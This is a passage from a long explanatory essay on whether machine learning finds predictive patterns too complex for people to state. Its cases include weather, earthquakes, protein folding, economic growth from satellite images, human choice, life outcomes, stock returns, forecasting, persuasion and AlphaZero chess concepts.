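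Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to challenge that limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the actual weather. They then computed a small change to the starting state that would reduce the forecast's error, applied it, and repeated the process many times. The final changes were, on average, about as large as the typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. These changes cut the error at ten days by 86%, and in a subset of 61 cases, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

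Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim argued that such states exist, so the atmosphere is predictable for longer than people thought. But a starting state can also reduce the error by compensating for GraphCast's mistakes. When they put the same states into Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. GraphCast also lacks the butterfly effect. In a test with nearly identical starting states, its errors doubled about once a day, whereas errors in detailed physics-based models grow faster at first.

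Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened these doubts. They left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself for each date. A correction with 90,112 adjustable numbers also cut the ten-day error by 86%, and one with only 1,536 cut it by 71%. If changing the model works as well as changing the starting state, neither result can show which of the two caused the original error.

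They then accepted changes to the starting state only if they also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The benefit from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. This suggests that part of the improvement is real, but much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now write that the possibility of overfitting "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation". The two-week limit remains in doubt, but nobody has shown that a forecast made in advance can beat it.

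### Laboratory earthquakes

A fault sticks while stress builds up, then slips. Seismologists know the basic mechanics but cannot measure the stress several kilometres underground, so some study small artificial faults instead.

In 2017 Bertrand Rouet-Leduc and colleagues studied a laboratory machine that slowly and repeatedly sheared layers of granular material until they slipped. Between slips, a sensor picked up faint sounds that researchers had taken for noise. The team divided the recording into short windows, calculated about 100 statistics for each, such as the variance of the signal, and trained a random forest to predict the time left until the next slip. On a later part of the recording, its predictions explained 89% of the variation in that time, compared with about 30% for predictions based only on the average interval between slips.

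The most useful statistic was the variance of the sound, which measures how loud the fault was. The sound grew louder as failure approached, and later work by the same group linked its power closely to the friction on the fault. People had missed the pattern because they had dismissed the sound, but once the random forest's results revealed it, they could describe its main part in one sentence.

Rouet-Leduc and two colleagues then applied the approach to the Cascadia fault off the west coast of North America, parts of which slip slowly about every 14 months without a damaging earthquake. They found a continuous faint seismic signal that tracked how fast the fault was moving. Slow slips happen often enough to provide training examples, but large earthquakes on a given fault may be centuries apart.

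### The aftershock dispute

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks occur. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into cubes five kilometres wide and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cube. The network used these stress changes to predict which cubes would contain aftershocks. It had 13,451 parameters and reached an AUC of 0.849 on held-out data, compared with 0.583 for the standard stress criterion.

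Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo replied in 2019 with a logistic regression that had two free parameters and also achieved an AUC of 0.85. Its only inputs were a cube's distance from the fault and the fault's average slip. As seismologists would expect, aftershocks are more likely close to the fault and after a larger slip.

DeVries and colleagues had themselves noticed that their network was doing something simple. Each of three standard summaries of the stress change accounted for more than 98% of the variation in its predictions. The result had looked more impressive than it was because the usual criterion was a weak baseline. Most cubes are far from the fault and have no aftershocks, so a model can score well just by ranking nearby cubes above distant ones.

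A large network that beats the accepted formula may therefore have found only a better short formula, so the accepted formula is not always the right baseline.

### Forecasting real faults

Seismologists can forecast how often earthquakes will occur in a region, particularly after a large one. The usual tool is a short statistical model called ETAS, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others:

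λ(t) = μ + Σ K · e^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here λ(t) is the expected rate at time t, μ is the background rate, and the sum covers all earlier earthquakes, with times tᵢ and magnitudes Mᵢ above a minimum M₀. The basic version has five numbers to fit: μ, K, α, c and p. In 2024 Samuel Stockman and colleagues tested five neural networks against ETAS on Californian earthquake records and found that none did better.

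No scientist has ever predicted the time, place and size of a particular large earthquake, according to the US Geological Survey. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined satellite positioning data from before 90 large earthquakes, and the combined data appeared to show the faults starting to slip about two hours in advance. Other researchers found that the signal disappeared once they removed noise shared by neighbouring stations.

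Despite these failures, faults may still have a complex warning pattern. In the two-part code described earlier, a longer model shortens the total description only if it applies to many cases, and records of large earthquakes contain very few. If the pattern is long and differs from fault to fault, neither people nor networks have had enough data to learn it.

### What AlphaFold uses

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and it usually folds into a particular shape. Christian Anfinsen's experiments around 1960 showed that the chain's sequence can determine this shape, which is generally the one with the lowest free energy, so in principle physics is enough to predict it. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins atom by atom. Those proteins had 10 to 80 amino acids, but many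 have hundreds and fold too slowly to simulate this way.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which its developers presented in 2020, mostly relies on evolution instead. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so the two positions tend to change together. Biologists had this idea by the 1990s, and by 2011 they could use it to predict the shapes of some proteins. A common method gives each sequence s a probability

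P(s) ∝ exp[ Σ hᵢ(sᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) ]

where hᵢ describes which amino acids are common at position i, and Jᵢⱼ describes which pairs go together at positions i and j. A strong J suggests that the two positions touch. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions and 400 possible combinations for each, which makes almost two million values of J, a list even longer than that of the million pushes.

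AlphaFold 2 added a network that had learned from about 170,000 known structures how to turn such signals into atomic positions. In a 2020 contest to predict newly determined structures, its typical error along the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. The other teams had access to essentially the same public data, so AlphaFold's advantage came from making better use of it.

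### Whether it learned the physics

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related protein sequences to work from, so it does not simply calculate shapes from physical laws. But it may have learned to approximate the energy of each shape. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested this in 2022 by giving it good and bad candidate shapes without any related sequences. Its confidence scores ranked the candidates well. They proposed that related sequences help the network find roughly the right shape, and that a learned energy function then refines it.

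Other tests suggest that any such function is unreliable for proteins outside the training data. Some proteins can switch between two folds. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues used several versions of AlphaFold to generate more than 280,000 predictions for such proteins. The predictions included the alternative folds of 35% of the proteins that had probably been in the training data, but of only one in seven from outside it, even after a similar number of further predictions. AlphaFold's confidence scores also failed to distinguish low-energy shapes from high-energy ones.

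In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, a newer version that also predicts where small molecules attach to proteins. They replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. The network still often put the molecule in the same place. A model that calculated the forces would have been much less likely to do so.

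AlphaFold seems to have learned a great deal about the shapes that evolution produces, and a rough version of the physics that applies to similar shapes. This fits Krakauer's argument that living things store long records of accidents. AlphaFold is better evidence for Smith's claim than the aftershock network, because no short model comes close to its accuracy. But some of what it has learned may be a large collection of separate facts about protein families, each of which a biologist could learn.

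In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) describe AlphaFold as a success in a setting that values performance over understanding. That is a reasonable objection to treating its predictions as an explanation of folding, but its predictions on new proteins still confirm that the pattern exists.

### From chemistry to topological materials

Smith cites the link between a material's chemistry and its topological properties as a pattern that may be too complex for people to grasp. A topological insulator, for instance, conducts electricity on its surface but not in its interior. This happens because its electrons' quantum states have a feature that small changes to the material cannot remove.

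Physicists can already find many such materials by calculating the electrons' states from quantum mechanics and checking how those states behave under the crystal's symmetries. Two groups published general rules for the symmetry check in 2017, and researchers have since applied them to tens of thousands of known crystals.

In 2020 Nikolas Claussen and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on the results. The trees predicted a material's topological class from its composition and crystal structure with 90% accuracy, orders of magnitude faster than the full calculation. Because they were trained on that calculation's answers, they offered a faster way to apply known physics.

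Much of the pattern also turned out to be short. In 2023 Andrew Ma and colleagues used machine learning to give each chemical element a single number τ, which they called its topogivity. To classify a material, one averages the numbers of its elements, weighted by how much of each it contains:

g = Σ f_E · τ_E

where f_E is the fraction of the atoms that belong to element E. If g is positive, the rule predicts a topological material. It is right a little over 80% of the time, and anyone with a periodic table that lists the numbers can apply it by hand. Ma and colleagues used it to pick out candidates that the symmetry rules cannot identify, and confirmed several with full calculations. The decision trees' higher accuracy is weak evidence of a longer pattern, because the trees also knew the crystal structure and the two studies used different data.

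Networks could add more where the usual calculations fail, as with materials whose electrons interact strongly. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* argues that such materials may be hard to compute from first principles but easy to learn from examples, because their properties tend to vary smoothly with conditions. The main obstacle may be too little data, though quantum computers could eventually supply more. The essay also raises the possibility that some quantum systems have a measurable signal that no ordinary computer could predict efficiently, even after training on examples. Such a pattern would be beyond both people and today's learning machines, though a quantum computer could still use it.

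## Markets, lives, choices and world events

Short laws have worked worst in human affairs, though a few have succeeded. Smith mentions auction theory, which predicts what companies will pay for online advertisements, and "gravity" formulas, in which trade between two countries grows with the size of their economies and shrinks with distance. Nobody has a comparable law for recessions, school grades or elections. If the world holds many stable patterns that are too long to state, Smith's argument gives a reason to look for them in human affairs. Finding them is hard because the records are short, and because people, unlike storms, may change what they do once somebody predicts it.

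### Economic growth seen from orbit

Smith's main evidence from economics is Khachiyan, Thomas and colleagues' *Using Neural Networks to Predict Microspatial Economic Growth* (2022). They cut daytime satellite images of American towns and cities into squares 1.2 or 2.4 kilometres wide, and trained a network to estimate the total income and population of each square. They divided the land into 4,710 urban regions and kept back whole regions for testing, so that the network could not score well just by recognising places next to those it had trained on.

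On those regions, the network's R² was 0.85 to 0.91 for levels of income and population, and 0.32 to 0.46 for changes in them between 2000 and 2010. An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, 0 means estimates no better than giving every square the average, and a negative value means worse estimates than that. Estimates of income changes based on the brightness of lights at night, a common satellite measure, had an R² of only 0.06 to 0.10.

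The network estimates changes in income over a decade from changes between images taken at the start and end of that decade. It therefore measures growth that has already happened, which is useful where no census exists. Smith called these results astonishing because he mistook them for predictions of growth ten years into the future.

Khachiyan and colleagues also tried the larger squares in later years:

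| Quantity | R² in held-out regions, 2000–2010 | R² in a later period |
|---|---|---|
| Population level | 0.91 | 0.92 (2020) |
| Income level | 0.90 | 0.89 (2017) |
| Population change | 0.46 | 0.20 (2010–2020) |
| Income change | 0.40 | −0.04 (2007–2017) |

The later test should have been easier in one respect, because it included places on which the network had trained. But the network's accuracy fell by more than half for changes in population and to zero for changes in income. Khachiyan and colleagues suggest that the slow recovery from the 2008 recession may have raised incomes without changing what a satellite can see. The later income data were also of lower quality, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

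The network seems mainly to detect how many people live in a place. For income per person, its R² was about 0.6 for levels but only 0.07 for changes. It tended to overestimate growth in stagnant and declining areas, probably because buildings remain after incomes fall. A person comparing both photographs could also notice new houses and roads, and nobody has tested whether a simple count of new roofs would work as well as the network. So although the study is good evidence that images contain economic information, it is weak evidence that the pattern is too complex to state.

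More recent work shows how easily researchers can mistake the failings of a poor method for error that no method could remove. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) studied Malawi and Mozambique, where repeated censuses cover the same places. Earlier models estimated wealth at a single date well, but their estimates of ten-year changes were often close to random. Zheng and colleagues first trained their own model on three million pairs of images, each showing one place at two times, so that it learned to ignore seasonal changes such as greening fields. After further training on census data, it reached an R² for changes in wealth of 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique. When the researchers gave it only 5% of the earlier census, these figures fell to 0.31 and 0.29.

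This model also uses images from both dates. Its internal features detect towns, road networks and farmland, which people can name, although the way it combines them may be complicated.

### Gambles and games

Psychologists have tried for centuries to write down how people choose between risky options. Most of their theories give each gamble a value of the form

V = Σ u(xᵢ) · π(pᵢ)

where xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ its probability. The function u describes how much a payoff matters to the person, and π how heavily the person weighs a probability. In expected utility theory, π leaves the probabilities unchanged. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, lets people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains.

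For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as any earlier study. They used neural networks to find the best possible u and π, then removed the restrictions step by step. The table gives the share of problems on which each model correctly predicted the gamble most people preferred.

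| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with the best u | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with the best u and π | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

The unrestricted network did better mainly because the value it gave one gamble could depend on the other gamble on offer. Peterson and colleagues then looked for the problems that the older theories predicted wrongly, and used what they found to build the mixture model. It has two versions of u and two of π, and blends them according to the pair of gambles. One version of u weights losses heavily. How the model blends the two versions of u depends mostly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs vary.

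The mixture closed about three-quarters of the gap between prospect theory and the unrestricted network. It still uses small networks to set the blend, so it isn't a short formula, but people can describe most of what it does. The unrestricted network showed that prospect theory was incomplete, and researchers then worked out much of what was missing.

Some of what was missing concerned the participants' attention. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested networks on data from a different source than their training data. Peterson's data came from people working online, and an earlier dataset came from 446 people in Israeli laboratories. A network trained on the laboratory data had a squared error (multiplied by 100) of 0.53 on new laboratory problems and 2.77 on the online ones. A network trained on the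 online data had an error of 1.30 on new online problems and 1.94 on the laboratory ones.

Online participants chose more randomly than laboratory participants when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues therefore assumed that some of them guessed and that the rest behaved like the laboratory participants, with extra noise. Adding this assumption to the network trained on laboratory data cut its error on the online problems from 2.77 to 1.53 and explained more than half of the difference between the two datasets. A network trained on a large dataset can thus learn a real regularity in how inattentive online participants respond, which researchers may mistake for a general rule about how people choose.

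Games between two players gave a similar result. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games in which each player picks one of two options and the payoffs depend on both picks. They measured how much better than random guessing a neural network predicted the decisions, then scored each theory by the share of that improvement it achieved. The classical theory, Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds perfectly to the other, scored 22%. A model in which players think one step ahead, dislike risk and make mistakes scored 82%. Using small networks to let the players' depth of reasoning and error rates vary from game to game raised the score to 97%.

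Part of this improvement has a simple explanation, which is that people make more mistakes in more complicated games. Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features such as how unequal the payoffs are and how many steps of reasoning a game needs. In a second experiment, people took longer and felt less sure of their answers in games the index rated as harder, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

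In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could predict the choices of new participants in those experiments as well as one with 70 billion, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. They think such models may be close to a noise ceiling, the best score possible given the randomness in people's answers, but add that a limitation of the training method could produce the same results.

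On 18 experiments outside the training set, however, larger models did clearly better, and performance showed no sign of levelling off with size. Predicting how people behave in familiar experiments may therefore take a much smaller model than predicting how they behave in experiments generally. But even the small models have hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody has shown how many of those are necessary.

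### Six outcomes for 4,242 families

Predicting what will happen to a particular person has proved much harder. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a study that had followed American children from birth through interviews with parents, teachers and the children. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years up to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers used the rest for scoring.

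The best R² on held-out families was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. Its four variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Every team also tended to predict poorly for the same families. This suggests that the data lacked information that all the teams needed, and rules out the explanation that a few teams chose the wrong algorithm.

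For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) carried out 114 interviews in 40 of the families to find out what was missing. They separate irreducible error, which depends only on the task, from learning error, which also depends on how researchers use the data. Irreducible error arises, for example, when a parent dies after the last survey, because no method can predict the effect on the child's grades from the survey answers. Learning error arises, according to Nautilus, when there are so many variables that an algorithm learns the wrong pattern. More participants would reduce it, but long studies can rarely follow more than a few thousand people. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

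In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. Like Breiman, they note that better measurements could remove some of the seemingly irreducible error. Changing the question also helps, since it is easier to predict whether people will have a child than when. They argue that nobody can know that a prediction is as accurate as it can be, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect in future. This is a good reason not to call lives unpredictable in general, but the missing information might still consist of a few simple facts, such as that death in the family, rather than a complex pattern.

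The Challenge could not have revealed a very long pattern in any case. Suppose that some pattern would raise R² from 0.20 to 0.25. If the errors follow a bell curve, knowing the pattern saves

½ · log₂(0.80 / 0.75) ≈ 0.047 bits

for each family. The teams trained on about 2,100 families, so the total saving is about 99 bits. Under the two-part code described earlier, a pattern that takes more than 99 bits to write down, or about a dozen letters of ordinary text, would cost more than it saves. The Challenge is therefore strong evidence that a few thousand families cannot support a long model, but weak evidence about whether lives follow long patterns.

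National registers are large enough for a better test. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a network on the work, income and health records of millions of Danes. It was better than the simpler methods they tried at predicting which adults would die within a few years. However, early death is unusually well recorded and can often be foreseen from illness.

### Why noisy records favour simple models

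*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, offers a general explanation for results like that of the Fragile Families Challenge. Many models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. The paper argues that when this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues gave another reason why the set of near-best models is often large. When outcomes are noisy, a flexible model tends to overfit, and an analyst who notices this switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform almost as well as the best one.

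American courts, for example, have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred facts about a defendant, but Rudin's group found a rule that was about as accurate on records from Florida. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

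This work seriously challenges the idea that complex patterns lie hidden in every messy social dataset. But it shows only that short models do as well as the long ones people have managed to train on the same records. Semenova argues that noise makes long patterns hard to learn whether or not they exist. The argument is also strongest for tables of facts about people, and long models clearly do better on photographs and speech.

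### The virtue of complexity in markets

Stock returns are extremely noisy, so Semenova's argument suggests that simple models should predict them well. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024). They tried to predict the US stock market's return for the next month from 15 measurements, such as interest rates and dividend yields. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random wave-shaped functions and fitted a coefficient for each one, using only the previous 12 months of returns.

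A model with 12,000 coefficients can fit any 12 observations, so a statistician would normally expect its predictions to be useless. Kelly and colleagues limited this overfitting with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. They proved, under certain assumptions, that a bigger model with the right penalty should give a better trading strategy. A small model leaves out part of the true relationship. Adding functions reduces that error, while the penalty limits the harm from noise. In their tests on historical data, trading performance improved as they added functions.

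Stefan Nagel disputed the interpretation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). With so many random functions, the forecast simplifies to

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

where r₁ to r₁₂ are the last 12 monthly returns. Each weight depends mainly on how similar the economic measurements in that month were to today's. For two sets of measurements x and x′, the similarity is approximately

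exp(−γ² · ‖x − x′‖² / 2)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them and γ sets how quickly similarity fades. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones. The forecast is therefore close to an average of recent returns, and trading on it means buying after the market has risen. Investors call this momentum. When the measurements jump around, all the similarities shrink, and the strategy bets less.

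According to Nagel, the strategy made money because this kind of momentum trading happened to work in the historical data. He tested the idea on artificial data in which rises tended to precede falls. If the method could learn from its training data, it should have learned to bet against recent returns. Instead, it built the same momentum strategy as before and performed badly.

Kelly and Malamud defended their position later that year in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity*. They maintain that larger models with suitable penalties should forecast better in general, a claim that does not depend on the 12-month example. With Zhou, they had reported the same effect for bonds, commodities and currencies. But momentum trading has worked in those markets too, so these results don't show that the models found anything more complicated than momentum.

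Nagel's criticism is convincing for the 12-month example, where the model had 12,000 coefficients but behaved like a rule that can be stated in two sentences. The history of a single market is also far too short to support a pattern that takes many bits to describe. A model that explains 1% of the variation in monthly returns would be valuable to an investor, but it shortens the description of those returns by only about 0.007 bits a month, or less than 9 bits over a century.

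Individual stocks provide much more data. In 2020 Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared methods on nearly 30,000 American stocks over 60 years. Their best neural network had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.40%, compared with 0.16% for a regression on three well-known variables. By the same arithmetic, several million monthly returns could justify making a model a few thousand bits longer, though fewer in practice because stocks rise and fall together.

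This is better evidence of a pattern that short formulas miss. But the most important inputs were familiar ones, such as recent returns and how easily a stock trades. Doron Avramov and colleagues later found that much of the profit from such models comes from stocks that are hard or expensive to trade. Investors may therefore be unable to exploit much of the pattern.

### Patterns that wear out when people use them

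Suppose a stock always rises 2% on Fridays. A trader who notices this buys on Thursday, which raises Thursday's price and leaves less of a rise for Friday. As more traders join in, the Friday rise disappears. A 2016 study by R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns of this general kind. Profits were 26% lower than in the original data after that data ended but before the papers were published, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some patterns were partly accidents of the original data, and the further drop suggests that investors read the papers and traded on them.

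Markets can remain partly predictable. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to spend money finding it, so some profit must remain to pay for the search. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), a purely theoretical paper, extends this argument to computing by applying epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure described earlier, to markets. It argues that a pattern stays profitable while few traders have enough computing power to find it, and becomes less profitable as their competitors catch up.

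One reason to look for complex patterns in markets is that traders remove the simple ones first. The patterns that survive should tend to be expensive to find, too small to be worth the trouble, or too risky to exploit. But a complex pattern that survives this way is only temporarily out of reach, and a fund that trades on it helps to destroy it.

People also react to predictions outside markets. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical model of an economy may fail once a government uses it to set policy. For example, inflation may have gone with high employment in a country whose government rarely caused surprise inflation. Once the government creates inflation deliberately, workers and companies come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, so the old relationship no longer holds.

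Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general version of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary training, the cases come from a fixed source. In theirs, the source D(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ, so the loss to minimise is

E[L(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. A school that predicts a student will fail may provide a tutor, which makes failure less likely, and the prediction then looks wrong because the school acted on it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if people react weakly enough to predictions, and the loss function is well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a model that is optimal for the behaviour it produces. Retraining may never settle if people react strongly.

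How quickly a model can follow such changes depends partly on cost. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that companies can cheaply update the models that choose advertisements and social media posts, but developers update the largest language models infrequently because training them is so expensive.

Forecasting a hurricane does not change its course, so a pattern in the weather can survive any amount of use. Smith suggested that the useful Cloud Laws might mostly concern complex systems such as bodies and societies. In societies, using such a law may break it, but a pattern can also last because people benefit from it. For example, drivers keep to the same side of the road even though everyone can predict that they will.

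### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, who took part in the Fragile Families Challenge as a researcher, and Sayash Kapoor based a general argument about AI on irreducible error. They accepted that machines can far surpass people at chess, where human limitations matter a great deal. But they argued that in many other tasks, chance causes most of the remaining error, and trained people already perform close to the best possible level. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

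The Forecasting Research Institute tests something close to this with ForecastBench, which asks people and language models to forecast future events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, after scores were adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) scored 0.081. The best language model scored 0.101, ahead of the general public. The institute calculated that, if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

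Narayanan and Kapoor expected machines and trained people to end up close together, so they would not be refuted if models caught up with superforecasters. A large and lasting lead over teams of people with tools would refute them. We cannot tell from Brier scores alone how much room remains for such a lead, because each score combines irreducible error with error that better forecasting could remove. A forecaster who is rightly 91% sure of every answer would have an average score of 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.08, all of it irreducible. Another forecaster could get the same score by being badly wrong about questions with predictable answers.

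One way to test whether forecasts can still improve is to average those of the best people and the best models. If the average reliably scores better than either group, neither has reached the limit of predictability. If it doesn't, both may have reached it, or they may be missing the same things.

A machine could forecast better than people without having found a complex pattern in history, because it can read the news in dozens of languages and revise thousands of forecasts every hour. People could understand each fact it used and still be unable to keep up. Wars and elections are also rare, so the record contains few examples from which to learn a long pattern specific to them.

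### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

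These results are strong evidence against the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. They bear less directly on the exact prediction, because giving to charity costs money but isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, and many donors are glad to have given.

Much of the machines' advantage may also come simply from how fast they can produce relevant factual claims. In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and adapting the message to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A human debater can understand and copy the strategy of offering more facts, but cannot recall relevant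 ones nearly as fast.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their current position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Persuasion is closer to the verifiable kind than it may seem, since a canvasser or a machine learns within minutes whether somebody has donated. A forecast about an election four years away is just as easy to score, but the result takes four years to arrive.

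## Experiments in translating what machines learn into human terms

When a machine predicts better than people, researchers can try to find out what it has learned and teach it to them. If people learn the pattern, they were able to grasp it but had not noticed it. If they don't, the pattern may be too complex for them, or the teachers may have explained it badly. Researchers have run such trials with chess grandmasters, eye doctors and members of the public. Others have tried to extract formulas or concepts directly from trained networks.

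### Chess lessons for grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games to copy, so it may have learned concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles.

For each position, AlphaZero's network computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered, and looked for the v with the smallest total weight that satisfied

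v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t steps of the preferred and the worse continuation. The weighted sum v · z scores how strongly the concept is present. Keeping the total weight small sets most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. To remove these, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human games could reproduce those concepts just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

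Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

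In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of that weakness, though the detour looks like a waste of time. Strong players know every part of this plan, but the grandmasters found such combinations surprising, and one described a similar idea as useful but "not natural".

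Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few players. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is unlikely to be pure chance. But the players might have improved without learning the specific concepts, because seeing a dozen strange solutions could prompt them to look for strange moves. Comparing them with a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much this effect contributed.

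The trial also cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters kept fewer than 2% of the candidates and were designed to favour teachable ones. A different measurement suggests that the unfamiliar part of that knowledge may be small. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and positions from grandmasters' games along 7,857, a difference of about 5%. But this count does not measure how much each direction matters for winning.

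The grandmasters learned to use these concepts from examples, much as people learn to recognise a face, but nobody has stated the concepts precisely. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop move only loosely, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position, and admit that they may have missed some of its depth.

### Teaching people to tell men's eyes from women's

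Neural networks are good at telling a man's retina from a woman's, but eye doctors at first had no skill at it. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what a network was using and teach it to people.

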